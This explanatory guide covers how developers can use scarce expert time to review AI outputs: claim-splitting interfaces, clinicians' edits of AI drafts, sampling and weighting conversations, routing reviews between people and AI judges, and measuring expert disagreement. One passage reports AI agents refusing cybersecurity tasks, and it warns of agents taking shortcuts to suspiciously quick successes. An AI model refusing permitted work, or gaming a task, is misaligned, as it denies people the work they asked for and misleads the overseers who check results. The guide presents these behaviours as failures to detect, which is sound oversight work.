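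In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to make the judgement itself easier. Their interface splits two long answers into short claims, greys out the less relevant ones and links claims that cover the same point. They asked 160 crowdworkers to choose the more helpful of two answers, using this interface for half the tasks and plain text for the rest. The crowdworkers' choices matched those in an existing dataset of human preferences 66.3% of the time with the interface and 61.6% with plain text. The gain was larger, at 6.4 percentage points, among people who were not fully certain of their choices. The crowdworkers took 18 seconds longer on average with the interface.

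That gain is modest for a task where guessing would score 50%. Shi and colleagues also removed questions that needed professional knowledge. A pharmacist might still find it quicker to check a list of claims about doses than a page of prose. But the list doesn't make it easier to notice what the answer leaves out, and the researchers consider the method poorly suited to judging tone or coherence. One participant warned that people who rely on the claims may never read the whole answer.

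### Making review less tiring

Much of the other guidance on interfaces is practitioners' advice. hamel.dev's *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends showing each output in its natural form, so that an email looks like an email. Reviewers should have the full trace available, with less important details collapsed, and the context they need on the same screen. Keyboard shortcuts for moving to the next trace or applying a label save time, and a counter such as "Trace 45 of 100" shows how much is left. The guide says these features have worked well in practice but gives no measurements, and it warns against adding more than a project needs.

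It also suggests displaying an automated evaluator's verdict beside the trace. This helps a reviewer find problems, but seeing the verdict may incline her to agree with it. If developers will later use her ratings to test the evaluator, the interface should hide its verdict until she has given her own.

Picking a reason from a list is quicker than typing one, and the answers are easy to count. But if the list offers only "inaccurate", "too long" and "wrong tone", an expert can't use it to report that the AI failed to ask about pregnancy. A developer can avoid this by collecting free-text comments first and building the list from them, with a text box for anything the list doesn't cover. The list should stay optional, since the researchers in Brussels suspected that every extra step discourages clinicians from responding.

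Dictation could help experts who work on their phones. *Editing with AI* suggests it for writing answers and giving instructions, but not for edits that depend on placing a cursor. The researchers did not test dictation.

### Learning from edits made in ordinary work

Clinicians who use AI drafts correct them as part of their job, so a developer can collect corrections without asking for extra work. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, studied this kind of editing using messages between patients and a rural US health system. The example of the woman with nausea comes from this Dartmouth research.

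They compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves. A trained language model looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the draft. Anything missing counted as an addition the clinician would have to make, and anything left over in the draft counted as a deletion. If *p* is the share of the draft that could stay and *r* the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covered, then:

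score = 2 × *p* × *r* / (*p* + *r*)

If a clinician could keep 20% of a draft, and the draft covered half of the clinician's reply, it would score 0.29. The researchers interpret that as 29% less editing. This assumes that adding a sentence takes as much effort as deleting one, which is doubtful when the new sentence requires medical thought.

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt listing the themes of good replies, scored 0.26. A much smaller model that the team trained scored 0.25. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored only 0.24. The measure therefore reflects personal preference as well as error, so a draft with a low score may still be good.

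The pattern was clearer across many replies. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special prompting or training did so in 2%. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. The draft about nausea was therefore a typical failure, which a developer could address by telling the model to ask questions first.

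No clinician edited a draft in this study and nobody measured time. Tim Burdick, a physician on the team, guesses in Dartmouth's account that drafts will help substantially only once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that trials in real clinics found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their workload.

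Real edits can also be hard to interpret because they do not always correct a mistake by the model. Jeong and colleagues, who are affiliated with the AI scribe company Abridge, examined 30,000 patient visits documented with an AI scribe and estimate that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support. For instance, a doctor might add a laboratory result that the scribe never received. Changing the model's prompt would not supply that result.

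The researchers sort edits by whether the change affects medical content or only style, whether the model had the information to get it right, and whether most clinicians would want the change. The last is the hardest to judge. Three nurse practitioners from a group of ten classified each of 25 edits as a general improvement or a personal preference, and all three agreed on only 16. A short comment from the person who made the edit could settle many of the disagreements.

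### Why an unedited draft is not proof of approval

A clinician may send a draft unchanged despite disagreeing with part of it, so not every unchanged draft should count as a success. The surgeons in *Editing with AI* left about three-quarters of drafts unchanged when they could edit them directly. One said he had let through advice to wait a week before washing one's hair, although he tells his own patients to wait two weeks, because the draft was "not completely wrong".

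Clinicians also miss errors. Biro and colleagues ran a simulation, summarised in PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75% considered the drafts safe, according to Epocrates. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

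An expert's acceptance of a draft is still some evidence of its quality. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in 1,570 drafts. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 for the rest. Clinicians apparently avoided many of the worst drafts, but the ones they used still had about one error for every four drafts.

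An unused draft does not mean that a clinician rejected it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of their AI drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. A developer should therefore record drafts as "sent unchanged" or "not used", and ask an expert to judge a sample of each before calling any of them good or bad.

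## Which conversations should an expert read?

An expert with limited time should read some conversations picked at random, to estimate how often the system fails, and some picked because they look suspicious, to find more failures per hour. The developer needs to record how each conversation was picked, because combining the two groups without adjustment would give a misleading failure rate.

### Random samples and how large they need to be

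In a random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the expert can find failures that nobody reported or expected. The share of failures in the sample is also a fair estimate of the share overall. The estimate's precision depends on how many conversations the expert reads and hardly at all on the total number.

If a share *p* of conversations contains a certain failure, each random reading has a chance of 1 − *p* of missing it. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* readings is:

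1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a failure in 2% of conversations and 100 readings, that is 87%.

| Failure affects | Seen in 40 readings | In 100 | In 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 87% | 99% | Almost certainly |
| 1 in 50 | 55% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 10% | 26% |

An expert who finds no failures can't conclude that there are none. If the true failure rate were 3%, she would still have about a 5% chance of reading 100 random conversations without finding a failure. If *n* random conversations contain no failures, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Forty conversations without a failure only show that the rate is below about 7.5%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such conversations, or 150 hours of reading at three minutes each.

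Estimates of common failures are also rough. Four failures in 40 readings suggest a rate of 10%, but the true rate could be from 4% to 23%. With 16 failures in 160 readings, the range is 6% to 16%. One week's sample therefore can't show whether last week's change to the prompt helped, unless the effect was very large. All these figures hold only if the expert recognises a failure when she reads it.

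### Small groups that matter

If 2% of a hospital assistant's conversations come from neonatal intensive care, an expert who reads 100 conversations at random will see only about two of them. *Stratified sampling* avoids this by dividing the conversations into groups, such as wards, topics or types of user, and drawing a random sample from each. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend reading extra conversations from small but critical groups, such as mental health crises that make up only 5% of a chatbot's conversations. They also suggest sampling conversations of different lengths, since long ones may go wrong in different ways from short ones.

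The developer has to know which groups matter before drawing the sample. Dividing conversations by ward won't help much if the failures depend on whether the patient's record contains scanned documents.

### Complaints and automatic triggers

A *trigger* is any sign used to select a conversation for review, such as a thumbs down, a software error or a user asking the same question three times. In the earlier example, where 20 of 20,000 conversations contained a tenfold overdose, an expert who reads ten at random has a 1% chance of finding one. If a program compares doses in the answers with those in the charts and selects 100 conversations, 15 of which contain real errors, an expert who reads ten of those at random has about an 80% chance of finding an error.

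Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, tested triggers that select conversations without extra calls to a language model. The triggers look for signs such as misunderstanding, a user giving up, a failed action or an assistant stuck in a loop. The researchers applied them to conversations from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and had people judge whether each selected conversation was informative for developers. Reviewers found 82% of the triggers' selections informative, compared with 74% for a simpler filter and 54% for random selection. The triggers kept their advantage at different levels of task success, so they weren't merely selecting obvious failures. But because over half of these conversations were informative, even a perfect trigger could not have doubled the random result. Triggers can improve on random selection by much more when failures are rare.

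Triggers can also miss failures that don't fit their rules. When Dubois and colleagues investigated why AI agents were doing badly on cybersecurity tasks, they searched the transcripts for words such as "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found some refusals but missed others that were worded differently. They therefore advise reviewing conversations that an automatic check did not flag, as well as those it did. They also suggest looking at suspiciously quick successes, in which an agent may have found a shortcut.

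A rule that flags too many conversations doesn't help an expert choose which to read. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a system that checks mental health chatbots' replies against rules written with clinicians. In a test of a policy of referring every conversation in which any relevant fact was undetermined, the system sent 431 of 500 to human review. An expert with time to read 40 would still have needed a way to choose among them.

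Some annotation software sorts conversations by priority. Potato's *Signal-Based Triage Queue*, for example, puts those with errors, thumbs-down ratings or low automatic scores at the top. This suits a team that works through the whole queue, but an expert who stops after 40 conversations will see only the kinds of problem that the scoring rules rank highest.

### Weighting the results

Suppose triggers catch 1,000 of 10,000 conversations. The expert reads 50 of these and 50 of the other 9,000, picked at random within each group. She finds 20 failures among the triggered conversations and 2 among the others. Dividing 22 failures by 100 readings gives a rate of 22%, which is far too high, because half of her readings came from a group that makes up only a tenth of the total. The developer can correct this by weighting each group's failure rate by its share of all conversations:

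0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.076, or 7.6%

That amounts to about 760 failures, 400 in the triggered group and 360 in the rest, so the triggers apparently miss nearly half of them.

In this example, the estimate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, roughly the same as if the expert had read 100 conversations chosen purely at random. But a random sample would have given the expert about 8 failures to learn from instead of 22.

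For measurement alone, the best split gives each group readings in proportion to:

*N* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

Here *N* is the number of conversations in the group and *p* is its failure rate. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*. It favours large groups and groups with mixed results, since a few readings are enough for a group where nearly every conversation passes. In the example, it assigns 22 readings to triggered conversations and 78 to the others, which would reduce the margin to about 4.4 points. The developer doesn't know the failure rates in advance, but can estimate them from earlier weeks.

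A very lopsided split makes the estimate unstable. With 90 triggered readings and 10 others, each of the ten represents 900 conversations, so a single failure among them adds 9 percentage points to the estimated rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem with estimates of rare coding failures. When the sample barely covered the relevant cases, reweighted estimates were far too low, or far too high if one rare failure happened to appear. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits how much any single case can count by mixing ordinary cases into a sample aimed at failure-prone ones.

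Failure rates from a deliberately skewed sample are easy to misread. Langfuse's *Error Analysis for LLM Applications* samples 100 traces from a phone-support chatbot built for someone's parent, choosing them for "coverage, not randomness". Only 11 of the 478 sessions had more than one turn, but 11 of the 100 sampled traces came from them. The guide reports that the chatbot impersonated the user's child in 58% of the 19 traces labelled so far. This is a good reason to fix the prompt, but it doesn't mean that 58% of all conversations had the problem.

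Weighting works only if the developer knows how likely each conversation was to be picked. If an expert scrolls through a list and opens whatever looks interesting, nobody can work out those probabilities afterwards.

### Conversations that an LLM judge is unsure about

An LLM judge can rate every conversation, so a developer might send the expert the ones where the judge reports low confidence. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested this idea with 500 imaginary three-sided dice, for which the right answers were known exactly. A language model read a description of each die, predicted the results of 100 rolls and gave its confidence.

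| Description of the die | Average error (0 to 2) | Stated confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak hint | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Hint about direction | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Strong hint | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The model's confidence was very high when its answers were no better than guesses, and low when they were almost all correct. Choosing the dice with the lowest confidence for extra labels worked no better than choosing dice at random.

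Lail also separates two reasons for uncertainty. A judge may not know what experts would think about a new drug, in which case an expert's label is useful. Or experts may be divided over whether a note is too long, and one more label won't settle that. To test the distinction on real disagreement, Lail used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. The study compared three ways of choosing a tenth of the pairs for further labels:

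| Choose pairs by | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Judge's estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Judge's total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Choosing pairs by estimated ignorance worked much better than choosing them by total uncertainty, but choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well. A developer can apply a similar rule without statistics by sending the expert the kinds of conversation she has reviewed least. The labels came from crowdworkers on a general language task, though, so the gain may differ for medical or legal work.

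An expert who reads only the cases a classifier is unsure about will also miss its confident mistakes. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence. For classifiers trained on labels from language models, the share was 11% to 39%.

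Disagreement between several judges can also trigger expert review, and Dubois and colleagues recommend using it to find unclear cases. It can't reveal a mistake that all the judges share, such as accepting the same outdated dose.

### Conversations unlike earlier ones

Software can convert each conversation into a list of numbers, with similar conversations getting similar numbers. A developer can then group the conversations and choose a few from each group, or pick those least similar to anything the expert has reviewed. This may reveal a new use of the system, such as nurses starting to ask a scheduling assistant about drug interactions, but it may also turn up many test messages and accidental clicks.

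Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* in the hamel.dev guide, warn that when software groups conversations, the results depend on which features it compares. Grouping by word choice might separate cardiology conversations from dermatology ones but put those with correct and incorrect doses in the same group.

The same software can search for repeats of a known failure. In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (2025), Husain and Shankar advise the expert to annotate at least 30 conversations before an AI agent searches the rest for similar failures. The expert then accepts or rejects each suggestion. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), they warn that an agent's guesses may lead a reviewer to overlook problems that take product knowledge to recognize, so starting the search earlier could bias the expert.

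### Routing some items to people and the rest to AI

Developers can have an expert read some conversations and leave the rest to an automated judge. In *Hybrid Preferences: Learning to Route Instances for Human vs. AI Feedback*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict which comparisons between two answers would benefit most from a human's label, and sent the rest to a language model. Reward models trained on this mix of labels did better than those trained on only human or only AI labels.

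For checking live outputs, the basic rule is to ask a person when:

chance of an error × cost of missing it > cost of review

Three minutes of a physician's time at $120 an hour costs $6. If a missed error costs $6,000 on average, review is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 0.1%. If a missed error costs $10, the chance must exceed 60%.

Estimating the chance of an error is the difficult part. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical model to predict when a language model would misjudge harmful content. The statistical model used the probabilities behind the language model's answer, its stated confidence and whether it had reported that the evidence or the policy was unclear. On a set of English texts judged by GPT-4o mini, the statistical model sent 148 items (16%) to people, compared with 331 for the best simple confidence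 rule. Given one right answer and one wrong one, it would rank them correctly 93% of the time, up from 84%.

The results on videos in 12 languages were mixed, and for some language models the predictor was worse than the simple rules at ranking errors. The reported dollar savings are also too high, because the cost formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. It removes the cost of missing the error and then subtracts that cost again.

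A single expert might struggle to supply enough data for such a predictor. The text version used about 3,500 training examples, which would take almost two years to label at 40 a week. The video version used about 800, or 20 weeks' work.

But trusting a judge's confidence without any training data is risky. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) set a target of 85% agreement with people and accepted GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 85%. On two of four datasets, no run met the target. A trained confidence score, used with a series of other models, met the target in 95% of runs on one of those datasets and 52% on the other.

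A routing system will also miss some errors, so developers need to plan for extra human checks. In *ACT as Human* (2025), an AI critic chose which AI-written labels people should check. With a perfect critic, people would have needed to check only as many labels as were wrong. Because the critic missed some errors, models trained on the corrected labels did slightly worse than they could have. Increasing the number of human checks by 10% almost eliminated the gap on four of six datasets.

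A developer who wants to know whether a difference is real can't replace a small set of human labels with a large number of AI ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science. With only 100 human labels, researchers would have wrongly reported an effect about 10% of the time. Adding AI labels without a statistical correction raised that rate to 30–40%. Corrections lowered the rate again but made real effects easier to miss.

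### When clever selection beats random choice

A good trigger can be many times better than chance at finding rare failures, as in the dosing example. The gains are smaller when measuring how often a system fails. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a small, cheap model answer each test question ten times. They grouped the questions by how much its answers varied in meaning and used the model's consistency to decide how many labels each group should get. Then they labelled random questions within each group and weighted the results.

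This method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. At that rate, 40 expert readings would give about the same precision as 47 to 56 random ones. On one benchmark, the researchers calculated that the method would do barely better if it knew the true variation within each group. Simpler methods that favoured uncertain questions and then reweighted each one individually did not beat random sampling. The tests used questions with checkable answers, and Liu and colleagues consider open-ended answers harder.

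Methods for selecting training examples have a mixed record against random choice. Hakimi and colleagues compared four methods with random choice, using up to 530 labels, and none was reliably better. A language model had already filtered the comments down to those about immigration, which left less room for selection to help. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found that choosing uncertain comparisons gave little or no advantage in training small language models, although each round took about 20 times as long. Choosing this way did protect one model from occasional severe losses of general ability. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which used a different selection rule, reports consistently better results than random choice.

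A developer can test a selection method by having the expert review some random conversations alongside the selected ones, without knowing which are which. If the selected conversations don't contain clearly more failures or more new kinds of failure than the random ones, the method isn't worth maintaining.

### A weekly plan for two hours

A reasonable starting plan divides the expert's 40 weekly conversations like this:

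| How to choose | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all conversations | 20 | 60 minutes |
| At random from those with a complaint or automatic trigger | 12 | 36 minutes |
| From topics or user groups she has reviewed least | 4 | 12 minutes |
| By similarity to a failure she noted earlier | 4 | 12 minutes |

No study has tested this exact split. hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) suggests reading 10 to 20 traces a week between larger reviews, mostly unusual ones. This plan includes more random conversations so that the expert can also measure the failure rate. She would read 80 random conversations over four weeks, which gives her a 98% chance of seeing a failure that affects 1 in 20 conversations. If she found no failures, she could estimate that the failure rate is below about 4%.

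The developer can estimate the overall failure rate from the 20 random conversations alone, including any that also set off a trigger. The software should shuffle all 40 conversations and hide why it chose each one, since an expert who knows that a user complained may look harder for a mistake. If the expert finds a failure in a random conversation that set off no trigger, the developer can write a new trigger for it. If most of the triggered conversations are fine, the triggers need to be stricter.

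The random share could be larger for a new system, because nobody yet knows which signs predict failure. Once the triggers have been shown to find failures, the developer can shift some of the time spent on random conversations to the ones they flag, but Husain and Shankar recommend keeping some random traces in every batch. After a major change to the system, the developer has to restart the count of random readings, because the old ones came from a version that users no longer see. Someone should look at complaints about possible harm the same day instead of waiting for the weekly session.

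## Whose judgement counts when experts disagree?

One named expert can usually decide what counts as a good answer for a product with a narrow purpose, while a second expert rates some of the same conversations to catch mistakes and oversights. Products that handle dangerous situations, or situations professionals disagree about, need several experts. In either case, the developer should find out why two experts disagree before deciding whose rating to keep.

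### Four reasons for a split verdict

Suppose two pharmacists review an answer in which a hospital's AI assistant gives the usual adult dose of a painkiller. One passes it and the other fails it. The second pharmacist may have misread a number. The instructions may require answers to be "safe" without specifying whether they must mention the daily maximum. The trace may not include the patient's kidney function, leaving each pharmacist to imagine a different patient. Or both may have understood everything and disagree about giving that painkiller to older people.

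| Cause | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The expert changes her rating when she rereads the answer | Correct the rating, shorten the sessions |
| Vague criterion | The experts read the same word differently | Rewrite the criterion and add examples |
| Missing context | The verdict depends on a fact neither can see | Show the fact, or allow "can't tell" |
| Professional difference | Each expert stands by her verdict and can defend it | Choose a standard and record both reasons |

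Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make similar distinctions after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers. They add a fifth cause, choosing the wrong rater, such as a language model when the developer wants to know what people prefer. They also warn against treating every disagreement as carelessness. Some managers have rejected annotators' work and refused to pay for it when the instructions were probably at fault.

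Having experts rate the same conversation again a few weeks later helps separate slips from opinions, because opinions are more likely to stay the same. Few teams try this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported such a check, and one of their interviewees said, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

A trial round can remove some of the vagueness in rating instructions. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 practice items to find gaps in its instructions before the real rating began.

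Missing context may matter more than experts expect. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met written criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked information or was ambiguously worded. Where the question was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% where nothing was uncertain.

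A developer can therefore reduce some disagreement by showing reviewers more of the patient's record, but probably not by much, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences in the physicians' strictness also explained little. Most of the disagreement was specific to the case, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how much of it came from slips because no physician rated the same case twice.

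### Agreement beyond chance

Two experts who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if they never fail the same conversation. Imagine two lawyers who each read the same 100 conversations and fail 10 of them, with 5 failures in common:

| | Second lawyer passes | Second lawyer fails |
|---|---|---|
| First lawyer passes | 85 | 5 |
| First lawyer fails | 5 | 5 |

Two experts each fail 10 of the same 100 conversations, and they agree on 90 of the 100. If each had picked her 10 failures at random, both would pass a conversation 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so chance alone would give 82% agreement.

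*Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement above chance the two experts achieved:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. If each lawyer had failed 50 of the 100 conversations and the two had agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

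Kappa becomes erratic when failures are rare. If two lawyers each fail one conversation out of the same 100, kappa is 1 when they fail the same conversation. It drops to about −0.01 when they fail different ones, even though they still agree on 98% of the conversations. This problem arose in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), where two annotators scored AI summaries of court rulings and gave most of them the same high rating. Reporting the table of passes and fails along with kappa is safer.

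The studies below also use two related measures. *Krippendorff's alpha* is also 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it can handle more than two experts and missing ratings. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which suits numerical scores, estimates how much of their variation comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters.

None of these measures shows that the experts are right. If both pharmacists overlook a tenfold overdose, their shared mistake raises their agreement.

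### How far experts agree about AI answers

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental health situations and judged whether each was desirable. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

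OpenAI calls this 71% to 77% agreement "fair" but does not correct it for chance. Kappa, which does, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if the experts called half of the replies undesirable, and 0.09 to 0.28 if they called only a fifth undesirable. The comparison between models can still be sound, since a strict psychiatrist and a lenient one may both prefer the same model. But the figures give much weaker support for the verdict on any single reply.

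An independent study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), found very low agreement among three psychiatrists who rated 360 replies by four language models to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight criteria.

| Criterion | ICC for one psychiatrist |
|---|---|
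| Active listening | 0.295 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 |
| Relevance | 0.256 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 |
| Correctness | 0.204 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 |

By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. Scores differed most on replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts and least on replies about ADHD, but the gap was only about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

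Interviews afterwards suggested that each psychiatrist was consistently applying a different standard. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and never seek help. The third put most weight on the user's culture and circumstances, which the model couldn't know.

Two of the psychiatrists applied very different standards to the criterion for boundaries. The third psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 because she wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if a reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Of the replies he gave a 4, she gave 96% a 2.

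Jafari and colleagues regard this as a difference in values that more training could not resolve. But part of the disagreement seems to come from a vague criterion. A developer could replace the 1-to-5 score with two yes-or-no questions, "Does it say it is an AI?" and "Does it suggest professional help?" The psychiatrists would probably agree on both answers. They might still disagree about whether the reminder should be compulsory, but someone could decide that once for the whole product instead of 360 times.

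Agreement was much higher in another study of the same subject, which used more concrete criteria. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. One rubric item was whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts when needed. Alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.15 across all criteria in the psychiatrists' study.

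The rubric may not fully explain the clinicians' agreement. They worked for Spring Health, which developed the rubric, and the researchers gave them feedback after every 30 conversations. The clinicians also rated whole conversations instead of single replies. Even so, they were unanimous on only 75% of judgements. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

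Agreement tends to be higher when experts check facts or defined issues. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters assessed chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease. Kappa for safety was 0.85, while the intraclass correlation was 0.65 for accuracy and 0.55 for empathy. Two lawyers in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reached an alpha of 0.87 using a detailed list of the issues in each case. Legal experts judging compliance with the EU's AI Act for *AIReg-Bench* (2025) reached 0.65. That rose to 0.79 when the researchers removed some annotators, but removing people who disagree nearly always raises agreement.

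Agreement among experts can also vary with the model they are rating. In *Optimizing Small Local Language Models for Culturally Competent Mental Health Counseling*, psychiatrists rated the cultural appropriateness of replies from different models. The reliability of their average score was 0.21 for GPT-4o and 0.58 for a locally adapted model. A developer who switches models should measure agreement again.

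### One deciding expert or several

hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator". This might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses contracts. She can listen to colleagues, but her verdict is final. The team gets decisions quickly and works to one standard. If a company feels it needs five experts to judge a single conversation, the guide suggests, its product may be trying to do too much.

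The guide gives no measurements, but the suicide-risk study offers some support. One of the three clinicians who rated each conversation was a psychologist. The clinicians split two to one on 113 judgements, and the psychologist was the dissenter in only 7. If all three had been equally likely to dissent, the psychologist would have dissented in about 38. The psychologist's ratings alone would have given almost the same results as the majority vote, at roughly a third of the cost.

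The three psychiatrists show the opposite danger. The first never scored a reply below 3 for boundaries, while the third gave nearly every reply a 2. If the company had relied on only one of them, its choice of expert would have settled the result, and nobody would have noticed because there would have been no other scores to compare. Jafari and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose which professional outlooks shaped a system. They also note that patients, carers and community health workers might judge replies differently from psychiatrists.

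A single expert suits a product with one kind of user, one accepted way of doing the job, and mistakes that are easy to fix, such as a law firm's tool for drafting contracts in its house style. A crisis chatbot needs several experts, as does a service used in countries with different laws or customs. For a general hospital assistant, the developer could put one person in charge of each subject, so that a pharmacist makes the final decision on doses and a palliative care nurse on conversations about dying.

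### A shared sample and a way to settle differences

A team can let one expert decide and still check her judgement. If she reads 40 conversations a week, a second expert could independently rate 8 of them chosen at random, which takes 24 minutes at three minutes each. Choosing only difficult ones would make the two experts seem to agree less often than they do overall.

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) sets out a procedure for scoring AI advice and recommends that two raters score at least 20% of items. If their scores differ by two points or more, the raters go through *adjudication*, in which they reread the case, exchange their written reasons and agree on a final score, which may differ from both originals. They record why they chose it. One-point gaps don't need discussion, but the team watches for patterns, such as one rater always being stricter.

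When ratings are pass or fail, experts can discuss every disagreement. Two experts who agree 90% of the time would have fewer than one disagreement to settle each week. They should give their ratings before they talk, since a junior nurse may otherwise defer to a senior doctor. If they still disagree after checking for slips, unclear wording and missing facts, the deciding expert chooses.

*Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (Bakshi, 2025) summarises advice from Husain and Shankar's course. The main purpose of discussing a disagreement is to improve the rubric for future conversations, not to persuade someone to change an old rating. Experts' criteria also shift as they read more examples, so each rating should be recorded with the version of the rubric used.

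Eight shared conversations a week are enough to start useful discussions but too few to calculate kappa. Even 60 give only a rough figure. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 AI replies offering emotional support. Kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user and 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user's view. The true value for endorsement could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

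Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can work in mental health. They argue that long discussions may produce conformity and that the procedure assumes a right answer exists. One of their psychiatrists said, "There's no blood test for a good response." This is a strong objection to treating the agreed score as the truth, but a weaker one to using adjudication to make decisions, because the team still has to decide, for example, whether a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI. The team can choose one policy and keep a record of the dissenting reasons in case it proves wrong.

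### What averaging hides

Averaging several experts' scores does make them more stable. If *r* is the reliability of one expert's scores, the reliability of the average of *k* experts is:

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For the three psychiatrists, *r* was 0.269 across all criteria, which gives their average score a reliability of 0.525. Reaching 0.80 would take 11 psychiatrists, or 42 for the boundaries criterion alone. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) found a similar effect in ratings of simulated AI counselling. Single experts had reliabilities of 0.20 to 0.26 on four criteria, and averaged scores had estimated reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.84. The estimates for averaged scores don't directly measure how reliable each transcript's average was, because different groups of experts rated different transcripts.

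But a stable average may describe a standard that no expert holds. When one clinician in the suicide-risk study chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm", the midpoint was "suboptimal but low potential for harm", which neither believed. Bentley and colleagues avoided this by taking the majority rating, but a majority vote also loses information. A reply that passes two to one looks the same as one that passes unanimously, even if the dissenter was the only one who noticed a dangerous drug interaction.

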